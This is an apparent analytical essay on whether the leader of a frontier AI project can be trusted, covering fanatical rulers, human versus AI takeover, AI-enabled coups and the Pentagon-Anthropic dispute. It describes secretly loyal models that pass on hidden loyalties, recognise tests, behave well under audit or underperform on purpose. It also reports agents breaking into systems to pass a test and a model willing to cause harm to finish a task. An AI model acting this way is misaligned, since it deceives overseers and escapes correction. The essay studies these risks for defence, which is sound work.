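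The survey is relevant because powerful AI could make cruelty much easier, although the result doesn't mean that one American in eight would build a hell. Most people with cruel opinions never act on them, partly because that takes effort, helpers and a strong stomach. Althaus and colleagues point out that giving an order to a sufficiently powerful AI might be as quick and abstract as answering a survey question. Even so, the people who end up controlling such a system will be few and unusual, so a survey of the public can't show what they want.

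### Would reflection change a fanatic's mind?

In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus doubts that powerful AI would always improve its owners' aims. Some people hope it would, because it could show owners where their beliefs are false and serve what they would want if they knew more and thought for longer. But Althaus finds it plausible that some fanatics would see giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and would use AI to make the world fit those beliefs.

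Althaus and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary theocratic ruler who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. To correct him, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI trying to do what is best for him by his own standards might spare him that realization and change the world instead. The person he wishes he were may also be more devout and unbending than he is.

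Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed building AI that follows people's idealised wishes, once considered what would happen if terrorists built it. He suggested that a group wise enough to align a superintelligence might also have the humility to take everyone's values into account. That could be true of a group that had to solve alignment by itself. But Althaus and colleagues reply that a faction could steal or adapt somebody else's method, and so control a superintelligence without having that humility.

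If developers instead trained an AI to follow fixed principles, whatever its owner wants, a faction in control would choose its own principles. Similarly, tetraspace argues in *Alignment to Evil* that any organisation that solves the rest of alignment can pick the AI's target, so a good outcome requires a commitment to the common good.

There is some evidence that AI can change stubborn minds. Althaus and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which conversations with GPT-4 weakened belief in conspiracy theories, even among strong believers. But unlike the people in that study, a faction that controls an AI company can retrain a model that disagrees with it, and may prefer that to changing its own views. Models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek already censor some topics in line with Communist Party propaganda.

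### Malevolent leaders

A leader can have terrible aims without any ideology. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Tobias Baumann discuss the danger from powerful people who are highly narcissistic, psychopathic, manipulative or sadistic. They recommend developing cheat-proof tests for these traits to help screen candidates for powerful positions. In 2026, Althaus and colleagues were less hopeful about screening. They consider most existing tests almost useless for this purpose, think better ones would probably take too long to develop, and doubt that AI companies or the US government would reject a strong candidate over a bad score.

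Fanaticism and malevolence often occur together, as they did in Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot, but they call for different responses. A malevolent person is usually selfish, so he may accept limits on his power if rivals offer him wealth and safety. Many fanatics would die for their cause and would treat such an offer as an insult. A fanatic's cruelty is also more likely to be systematic, because he thinks it is right.

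### Are accelerationists or safety advocates a faction?

The three marks are useful only if people also apply them to their own side. AI accelerationists want development to go as fast as possible. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen calls preventing AI that would have saved lives "a form of murder." This judges people who want to slow down very harshly and leaves little room for doubt about what AI will do. But he also writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and he doesn't call for violence. The main worry about an accelerationist in charge of the leading project would be carelessness.

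Critics sometimes call AI safety advocates a faction too, and the charge isn't absurd. Many of them know each other, share a moral outlook and believe that everyone's survival is at stake, a belief that can excuse almost anything. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries enforcing a ban on large training runs should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing governments using force to uphold an international agreement, as they may with other treaties. A private group carrying out a pivotal act would have no such authority. However, safety advocates argue constantly about how likely disaster is, and most of them regard AI company staff as mistaken colleagues rather than enemies. Althaus and colleagues sympathise with effective altruism, a movement closely tied to AI safety, but concede that it could become fanatical.

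Neither group looks much like the movements that killed millions. People who see competition with China as a struggle between good and evil deserve the same scrutiny, especially since fanatical anti-communism led to mass killings in Indonesia. In all these groups, beliefs about high stakes are most dangerous when the people who hold them have power and nobody can overrule them. It would be more informative to know what each group would do with a leading AI project if it lost a court case or an election.

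### Could a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Althaus and colleagues think that the very worst futures may come from obedient AI in the hands of fanatical or malevolent people. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares human and AI takeover more generally. He first considers the average case, where he expects AI to have better values than humans. People often fall short of their own moral standards, partly because evolution and everyday life have rewarded them for being selfish when they could get away with it. The AI models of early 2025 seemed to him kinder, more patient and more honest than the average human. Developers can also watch a model in training much more closely than a society can watch its members, and can choose to reward good behaviour.

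But the average AI wouldn't seize power, and neither would the average human. An AI takeover would suggest that the AI's training had failed badly. People also know much less about the range of values that future AIs might have than about the range of human values. If AI values vary more widely, the AIs that seize power could be worse than the humans who do, even if AIs are better on average. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that human values average 50 points with a standard deviation of 15, that AI values average 60 with a standard deviation of 40, and that only those who score below 20 would seize power. If both groups follow a bell curve, the humans who would take over average about 14 points and the AIs about −1.

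Davidson thinks a cut-off like this is misleading, because whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on its willingness to cooperate and obey the law, and only partly on its long-term goals. Developers might teach an AI to value human welfare but fail to teach it to accept correction. If goals and obedience were completely unrelated, the AIs that took over would still average 60 points. He also expects AIs to pursue goals that humans would recognise, since both learn many of the same concepts from the world.

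Selection affects humans too, so someone who seizes the world is likely to be self-obsessed and ruthless, and humans can be sadistic or vengeful. Many rulers are cruel because it helps them get or keep power, so Davidson suggests that one with no rivals left might behave better. This doesn't apply to an ideological faction, since fanatics who hurt people they think deserve it have no reason to stop once they are secure. Davidson also expects an AI that took over to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human would, though a human could avoid them by taking an AI's advice. He leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, but calls his work a rough research note and isn't very confident in it.

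Commenters who preferred the human ruler argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI with unintended goals could kill everyone as a side effect. They added that if people survive under an awful ruler, things might improve later. Another commenter replied that no ruler has ever been able to do without other people. Hitler needed his inner circle, the commenter said, and might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with machines. The defender of the human option answered that rulers mostly want things from other humans, whether love or fear. That may well be true, but it would keep only some people alive. The hope of later improvement is also weak, because AI could help a ruler lock in his regime.

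Another commenter pointed out that AI models hadn't faced the incentives people face, and that people also talk more nobly than they act. Others argued about which worlds to compare. For someone deciding whether to work on alignment, the relevant comparison may be between a world where alignment narrowly fails and one where it narrowly succeeds. An almost aligned AI would probably keep some human values, which would make its takeover less bad. But if alignment is very hard, AIs that take over will probably be more common and have worse values. Davidson's conclusion could therefore be right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard.

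### How good is AI character now?

The incidents of 2026 count against the idea that AIs are reliably kind, and they resemble a problem Davidson worried about. He expected future models to get most of their later training on automated tasks that reward success, which might make them productive without making them good. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test, Claude was willing to cause harm to finish a task, and Anthropic's experiment with its flawed training environments made a model more aggressive. The systems acted more like ruthless employees, and nothing in these cases suggests hatred or a desire for revenge. Davidson feared that AIs with a ruthless drive to succeed might use the future for something almost worthless to humans.

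AI systems could be cruel too. Qureshi describes work by the researcher Owain Evans and his team in which small changes to models' training data produced broadly awful personalities. The models suggested stealing cargo from ships, added Hitler's cabinet to the guest list for a historical dinner party and wrote a story about travelling back in time to kill Einstein in his crib. These responses are far less serious than taking over the world, but they make it harder to assume that a misaligned AI would be indifferent rather than malicious. A faction could also make such changes on purpose.

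This evidence makes AI takeover look somewhat worse than it did in early 2025, which probably strengthens the case for preferring an ordinary selfish ruler. It doesn't settle whether AI takeover would be worse than a ruler who wants large numbers of people to suffer, because even a ruthlessly efficient AI would have no particular reason to keep its victims alive and in pain.

### When does help with alignment do harm?

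Intent alignment raises the chance that the leader gets what it wants, so helping a leader with alignment is good only if the leader's success would be better than what would happen otherwise. Suppose the alternative is an AI takeover that leaves nothing of value, worth 0. Suppose also that the faction's rule would probably be oppressive but bearable, worth 20, with some chance that it would torture its enemies forever, worth −100. On these numbers, helping the faction is better than not helping if the chance of torture is below about 17%. If a misaligned AI would still create some value, so that its takeover is worth 15, the chance of torture has to be below about 4%.

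Refusing to help the faction could lead to outcomes other than AI takeover. A faction that can see its AI disobeying might wait, which would give a better actor time to catch up. Refusing would then do more good than the example suggests. But a faction certain of victory might ignore the warning signs and go ahead, and fanatics are prone to that kind of certainty.

The possibility that an ideological faction is in control is mainly a reason to be careful about helping a particular leader. Published alignment research helps whoever is ahead, and we don't know who that will be. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the leader is ordinary, with success worth 50, and a 10% chance that it is a faction with a 30% chance of torturing its enemies, which makes its success worth −16. The expected value of the leader's success is then about 43, far better than either value for an AI takeover. So a small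 risk of a terrible leader doesn't justify giving up on alignment research in general. Someone who joins a company or government project, or gives it methods that nobody else has, needs to be much more confident in the people in charge.

Security against theft keeps models away from outside factions, but it also protects a faction that already has them. Althaus and colleagues support proposals to train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups, even when executives or officials order it to. Such training limits what a bad leader can do with an otherwise obedient system, but a faction that controls the training could remove those limits.

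In a reply to the study, Doane argues that the real need is for structures that stop fanatics from using AI without accountability. Stalin, Hitler and Mao dismantled the structures that let people object to their decisions. Developers and governments would have to build such protections while the people in charge still accept limits on their power.

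## Can being far ahead make a leader less trustworthy?

In the formula for *W*, a leader's aims, care and lack of constraint don't depend on the size of its lead. This assumption simplifies the arithmetic but is probably false. A developer that listens to its board and regulator while rivals are a month behind may ignore them once it is two years ahead.

A leader with good intentions could become less trustworthy in three ways. Power may change the people in charge for the worse. Power-seekers may replace them, because control of a project with a long lead is worth fighting for. Or a government may take over the project, for good reasons or bad ones. In each case, the damage depends on whether anyone can still intervene, and a long lead can make the leader much harder to stop.

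### How a lead weakens the checks on a leader

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They write that such AI would make possible workforces loyal to one office-holder, loyalties hidden inside AI systems, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

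Even a leader who isn't a dictator could use obedient AI to replace people who might refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army buying robots during a crisis and training them to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody settles which comes first, the robots may follow an illegal order. A coup wouldn't require replacing the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. A company could lose its internal checks in the same way. The project furthest ahead will probably be the first that can run without its researchers, including those who would have objected or gone to a journalist. But a close race is also dangerous, because fear of a rival pushes armies to deploy robots before anyone has worked out whom they should obey.

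Hidden loyalties could start inside the leading project. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of his engineers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. Years later, the army buys robots that these systems designed. It tests them thoroughly but finds nothing, because the robots recognise the tests and behave well. They carry out a coup when he gives the order.

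The army's chance of catching a hidden loyalty in an AI system depends on how far apart the leading AI projects are. If several are about level, each can examine the others' systems, and a government can use one company's AI to monitor another's. If one project is far ahead, outside auditors have weaker tools than the people who may have hidden the loyalty. The leader could audit itself, but the AI systems it uses for the audit might share the loyalty.

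Exclusive access grows most directly with the gap. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer projects at the frontier as costs rise, as AI speeds up the leader's own research, and perhaps as governments merge projects. Developers also use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that delay matters more as progress speeds up. If AI research ran ten times as fast as it does today, a company that held a model back for three months would have a lead over the public equal to thirty months of progress at today's pace. A lead of a few months could then give its holder enormous power, so *h*, the lack of constraint, may rise with the lead.

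Inside the project, executives could demand unrestricted use of the best models to raise productivity, and officials could demand it for national security. Secrecy makes this worse, because if only a few people know how capable a model is, nobody else knows there is anything to worry about. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on outside tests.

Some secrecy is meant to protect the public. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their strongest hacking models in 2026 for this reason, but such restrictions leave those capabilities with fewer people. Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted groups, such as auditors, safety institutes and different branches of government, and letting them monitor one another. For hacking capabilities, they suggest starting with the people who defend critical systems.

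A leader may not need a coup to take power. Hadshar warns in *Extreme power concentration* that technologies for surveillance, persuasion and control could let small groups entrench their rule. Elections and courts could continue but lose much of their effect. Davidson and colleagues compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper, and the citizens have less bargaining power.

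### How real are secret loyalties?

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some of these loyalties survive black-box audits, in which the auditor can question a model but can't look inside it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes one such experiment, in which Lamerton and Roger trained models from the Chinese Qwen family to favour a particular person or group under specific conditions.

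Those loyalties were narrow. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a scheme from Kwon and colleagues that sorts loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses its actions. At one end, a fixed trigger produces a fixed action, such as inserting a particular security flaw. At the other, the model constantly judges how best to serve whoever it is secretly loyal to. A coup would probably need a loyalty close to the second kind, and the experiment with Qwen doesn't show that anyone can build one.

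In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a publicly released model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, a model can start to favour its owner without anyone planning it. But the behaviour was easy to spot, and consulting Musk's opinions is much less serious than plotting on his behalf.

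Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, thinks defenders have structural advantages, although they still have work to do. An attacker's model may not learn the loyalty its trainer intended. Experiments by Evans and his team showed that training can change a model's personality in ways nobody planned, so an attempt to build a loyal model could produce one that behaves strangely, which would help others notice it. This is more reassuring about an outsider who tampers with some training data than about a leader who controls the whole project and can keep trying until the result looks right.

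### What if the AI turns on the coup-maker?

One objection is that a would-be dictator who hands an army to AI may lose control of it to the AI. Anyone who understands alignment should fear this, and that might deter them.

Davidson and colleagues reply that misalignment would deter people from using AI to stage a coup only if they could detect it. A misaligned AI could pretend to be loyal, help them carry out the coup, and later take power from them.

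The reply seems right to me, because a leader's overconfidence doesn't disappear when the prize is a country, and the people most tempted to try a coup are probably not the most careful. The objection still has some force against cautious leaders, who would want strong evidence that their AI was loyal before trying one. Unfortunately, a long lead gives them time to collect that evidence, and the extra months of alignment research that make a good leader's AI safer also make a bad leader's AI more dependable.

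### Which safeguards could a leader remove?

Davidson and colleagues recommend setting rules against using AI for coups, enforcing them with technical measures, and spreading power so that one person can't cancel both the rules and the measures. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. The table lists the main protections, and its last column is based partly on their remarks and partly on who would control each one.

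| Safeguard | Could the leader remove it? |
|---|---|
| A published description of how models should behave, including a ban on helping with coups | A company's chief executive could rewrite it, but staff and users might notice |
| Training models to refuse, and reviewing logs of how people use them | Yes, if the leader controls the technical staff or has replaced them |
| Audits for secret loyalties by outsiders | The leader could refuse access to the training data and the model's internals, unless the law requires it |
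| Security rules that need several people to approve access or changes | Yes, but the others would have to agree or lose their jobs |
| Contract terms that limit how a government uses a model | Neither side can change them alone, but both could agree to |
| Oversight by legislators, courts and several agencies | A company can't remove it, but a head of state might weaken it |
| Military AI from several independent developers | A head of state might, and a very long lead could leave only one good supplier |

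Some cheap measures could keep working even if a developer's intentions changed. The developer could take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies of the fingerprint in several places, so that anyone holding one could later check the model for tampering. It could also train models to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

Safeguards can be worth having even if the leader can remove them. Davidson and colleagues think many people who would take an easy chance at power wouldn't spend years creating one. A chief executive may never try to seize power if he first has to dismiss the security team. Safeguards that slow development only a little also give him fewer excuses to remove them.

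Their broadest reason for hope is that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have an interest in making it impossible for anyone to do so. This argument gets weaker as one actor pulls ahead. A company with five close rivals can gain a lot from a rule that binds all six, but once it is two years ahead, the rule mainly binds that company. Safeguards that depend on the leader's consent therefore have to come early, while the leader still fears that somebody else will win.

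### Does power change people?

Experiments give some support to the idea that power corrupts. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder, Pralong and Antonakis, 2015), people played a game for real money in which a leader decided what everyone earned. Some options gave the leader more but left the group as a whole with less. In the first study, of 478 participants, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In the second, of 240 participants, leaders made decisions repeatedly. The more honest leaders took less at the start, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

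Both studies manipulated power directly, so greedy people seeking power can't fully explain the result. But the sums were small, the game was short, and the leaders had no staff to argue with and no reputation to lose. An AI company's chief executive would have far more to gain and, at least at first, far more people watching.

Other evidence suggests that power mostly reveals what people were already like. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), DeCelles and colleagues asked 102 students to write about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. The students then chose how many points to take from a shared pool, up to ten each. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5. Among those who wrote about power, students who cared little about being moral took about 7.5, while those who cared a lot took about 5.5. So feeling powerful seemed to make some people more generous.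 But writing about power is a weak stand-in for holding it, and many experiments that use this kind of prompt have failed to replicate.

It is hard to tell from history whether power makes leaders less trustworthy, because rulers aren't chosen at random and the kind of people who gain power may already be different. Stalin and Mao did terrible things with absolute power, but both had been ruthless on the way to it. George Washington gave up command of his army and later the presidency, but he may have been an unusual man to begin with.

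Choosing the right leader could solve much of the problem if power only reveals character, but if power changes it, even a perfect choice could fail a few years later. The evidence is too thin to rule out either possibility, so it makes sense to want limits even on a leader who seems good now.

### The founders who feared an "AGI dictatorship"

In 2017, some of the people who built OpenAI worried that being far ahead could make a leader less trustworthy. They expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Musk, then one of OpenAI's co-chairs, feared Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

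By September 2017, the founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Musk proposed that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected this to change quickly, with the board growing to perhaps sixteen people and his share of the influence falling to about a quarter.

On 20 September Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that the plan gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. They acknowledged that Musk had said he didn't want this, but worried that once the company made real progress, he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because a company close to AGI would matter much more than any individual. They advised against setting up the company in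 a way that would let Musk make himself a dictator if he wanted.

Sutskever and Brockman could have this concern even if they believed Musk, because he might want something different later, when nobody could refuse him. They also admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they were thinking about their own financial returns. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and that discussions were over. He left the following February, and in 2023 he started a competitor.

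The emails don't show that a lead corrupted anyone, because OpenAI wasn't clearly ahead in 2017. The selection is also slanted, since OpenAI published it while fighting Musk in court. The case brought out less flattering material. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* quotes Brockman's private notes: "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." Fear of a dictatorship was probably only one of Brockman's motives.

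The same email raised doubts about Sam Altman. Sutskever and Brockman told him they couldn't fully trust his judgements, didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and wondered whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Altman became chief executive anyway. Of the four people negotiating, two wanted that job and the other two distrusted their motives, years before the company had a widely known product.

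A larger lead would attract more determined candidates for the top job. Suppose one candidate in ten badly wants power for its own sake. If each has an equal chance, the power-seeker gets the job 10% of the time. If the power-seeker fights hard enough to be five times as likely to win as any of the others, this rises to about 36%. After three such changes of leadership, the chance that at least one power-seeker has held the job is about 73%, compared with 27% if nobody had an edge. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why an outsider shouldn't put too much weight on a founder's virtues.

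The founders expected the project to change hands again. In July 2017, Brockman sketched a path from non-profit to for-profit and then to "Government project (when: ??)".

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can influence a developer without nationalising it. In 2026 the US Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, tried to make Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept those two limits. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to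 accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, described two threats beyond losing the contract. The department might label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to force the company to remove its limits. He pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

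Hegseth made the risk designation on 3 March, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Even so, Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

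Anthropic says it objects to fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, but Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, says the company's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes him arguing that weapons developers make up the department's supply chain, so a supplier they can't use is a risk to it. According to the same article, the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after talks had collapsed.

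Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found one designation unlawful. She concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

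On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude so that it wouldn't do work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions wasn't this kind of risk under the law.

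On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The designation remained in force in late November.

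Both sides have a serious argument about constraint. Voters can remove the president but not Amodei, so it is reasonable to ask why Amodei should decide which lawful orders the army's software will follow. The majority's fear that a developer might quietly change a model to suit itself also resembles the fear of secret loyalties. But requiring orders to be lawful protects citizens only as well as the law and the officials who interpret it do. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are also two of the tools that Davidson and colleagues worry a head of state could misuse.

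The dispute also tests one of their safeguards, contract terms, which they hoped would hold because a government can't change them alone. Anthropic kept its terms, but the department could punish the company and stop using Claude, and Amodei says the department will contract only with developers who accept any lawful use. The limits therefore protect the public only if the other leading developers insist on them too.

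If Anthropic's lead had been so long that no other company's model came close to Claude, the department would have found it harder to walk away, and Anthropic could have held out more easily. But the department would also have had a much stronger reason to compel Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, so being irreplaceable may weaken a developer's position against a government with such powers.

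Anthropic could afford to refuse. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and a smaller company might have given in by the deadline. The courts have also constrained the government, but only partly. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that a California court barred the administration from enforcing a broader ban on Claude well before the August ruling, while the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation during the case. The Washington case was still open more than eight months after the designation. A government that took over a project during a fast takeoff could finish using its advantage before a case like that ended.

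## How can outsiders tell whether a leader deserves trust?

The appeals court in Washington could disregard Anthropic's intentions because the law concerned only what the company does. But a government deciding whether to race a leader, or a researcher deciding whether to work for one, needs some view of what the leader wants and whether that will last. Scholars of international relations have long debated the same problem between states.

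### Judging another state's intentions

Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that nobody can reliably tell whether a great power deserves trust, because neither its domestic character nor its behaviour is a dependable guide to its intentions. A democracy may still want to expand, for example, and a government that cuts its army may be saving money for a later build-up. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, he warns that great powers respond to this uncertainty by strengthening their forces and alliances, which can lead to arms races and even wars. In a later book, he examined pairs of states that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States around 1900 and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War, and concluded that even they had mistrusted each other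 and struggled for advantage.

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and colleagues (2016) replied to Rosato in *Correspondence*. Glaser and Kydd had already written books explaining how a state might learn something useful about a rival without ever being certain.

Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) distinguishes security-seeking states, which arm because they are afraid, from greedy states, which want to expand even when they are safe. The two can look identical from outside because both build weapons. A security-seeker can sometimes reveal itself by buying weapons that are good for defence but poor for attack, which a greedy state would find much less useful. AI developers have fewer ways to do this. A company that fears a careless rival and a company that wants to dominate the world both buy chips and train larger models, which serve either purpose.

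Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) is about costly signals, meaning acts that a bad actor would lose too much by imitating. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have needed those tanks. A signal has to hurt a bad actor more than a good one. If a billion-dollar donation to safety research costs both the same, it is mostly evidence of the donor's wealth.

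### How much should a signal change?

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader is good. Suppose also that a good leader would make some sacrifice, such as letting an outside body stop a release, 80% of the time, and a bad leader would do so 20% of the time. Out of 100 such leaders, 40 good ones and 10 bad ones would make the sacrifice, so the chance that a leader who makes it is good rises to 80%, while the chance for a leader who refuses falls to 20%.

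The same leader might instead promise to develop AI responsibly. If 90% of good leaders and 90% of bad leaders would make that promise, 45 of the 50 leaders in each group do so, and trust stays at 50%. The table compares these cases with two in between.

| What the leader does | Good leaders who would do it | Bad leaders who would do it | Trust afterwards, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a costly step | 80% | 20% | 80% |
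| Takes the same step under heavy public pressure | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Takes a weaker step that leaves it in control | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Makes a cheap pledge | 90% | 90% | 50% |

In the first section's calculation, an increase from 50% to 80% would raise the expected value of handing dominance to a leader from about 50 to about 74 when alignment is easy. So even if Rosato is right that intentions are never certain, a good signal can still change what a strategist should do.

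The harder problem is that the leader may change. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon describes a commitment problem between a rising state and a declining one. The rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. The declining state knows this and may attack while it still can. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman objected to Musk's plan for OpenAI for much the same reason.

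If a good leader has a 10% chance each year of turning bad or losing its place to a bad one, and bad leaders never improve, 80% confidence that the leader is good falls to about 47% after five years. Fearon distinguished signals that sink costs, where the sender bears a loss immediately, from signals that tie its hands, where it bears a loss later if it breaks its word. Sunk costs can reveal what a leader is like now, but only tied hands offer much protection if the leader changes.

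### Words

Most public evidence about the aims of AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Chief executives all say they want to cure diseases, so the claim tells an outsider very little about any one of them. An offer to accept limits is more useful evidence if the limits would mainly hurt someone with bad plans. For example, an outside audit for secret loyalties would expose a would-be dictator's plot, while an honest leader would lose only some privacy.

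Specific promises are better than general ones if someone can check them. OpenAI promised to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, said the company hadn't kept this promise, and that Altman responded by reaffirming it. The reaffirmation didn't reveal how much computing power the safety teams had received. Altman also said that OpenAI had removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke their stock options. Removing the clauses was an improvement, but while they were in force, the silence of former staff was poor evidence that all was well.

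Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found weakened or abandoned pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. If four leading companies all retreated from similar promises, outsiders could infer little about whether a company would keep such a promise from the fact that it had made one.

### Two scorecards

A leader's record should be harder to fake than its statements. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company hires outsiders to attack its models in search of weaknesses. A company earned a point only if the researchers found something it had published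 by the end of 2024 showing that it met the indicator.

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13%. The average was 53%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

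A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't publish what it did. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security in particular, and some signatories mostly don't develop their own models. Wang and colleagues also can't show whether the companies changed anything because of their promises. They recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and require disclosures that the public can verify.

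OpenAI's top score shows another limit of checklists, which can record that a company ran its safety tests but not whether a bad result would have stopped the launch. The score covers 2024, when three employees told the *Washington Post* that the company had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May deadline. One of them said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe (Ayag, *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*). OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the process had been stressful for staff.

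The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is broader, grading nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It uses the American school scale, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. The table includes the two areas most relevant to a leader's care and constraint.

| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
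| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

The winter edition also gave every company a D or an F for existential safety, and the institute said at the time that none had a plan for safe superintelligence, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025).

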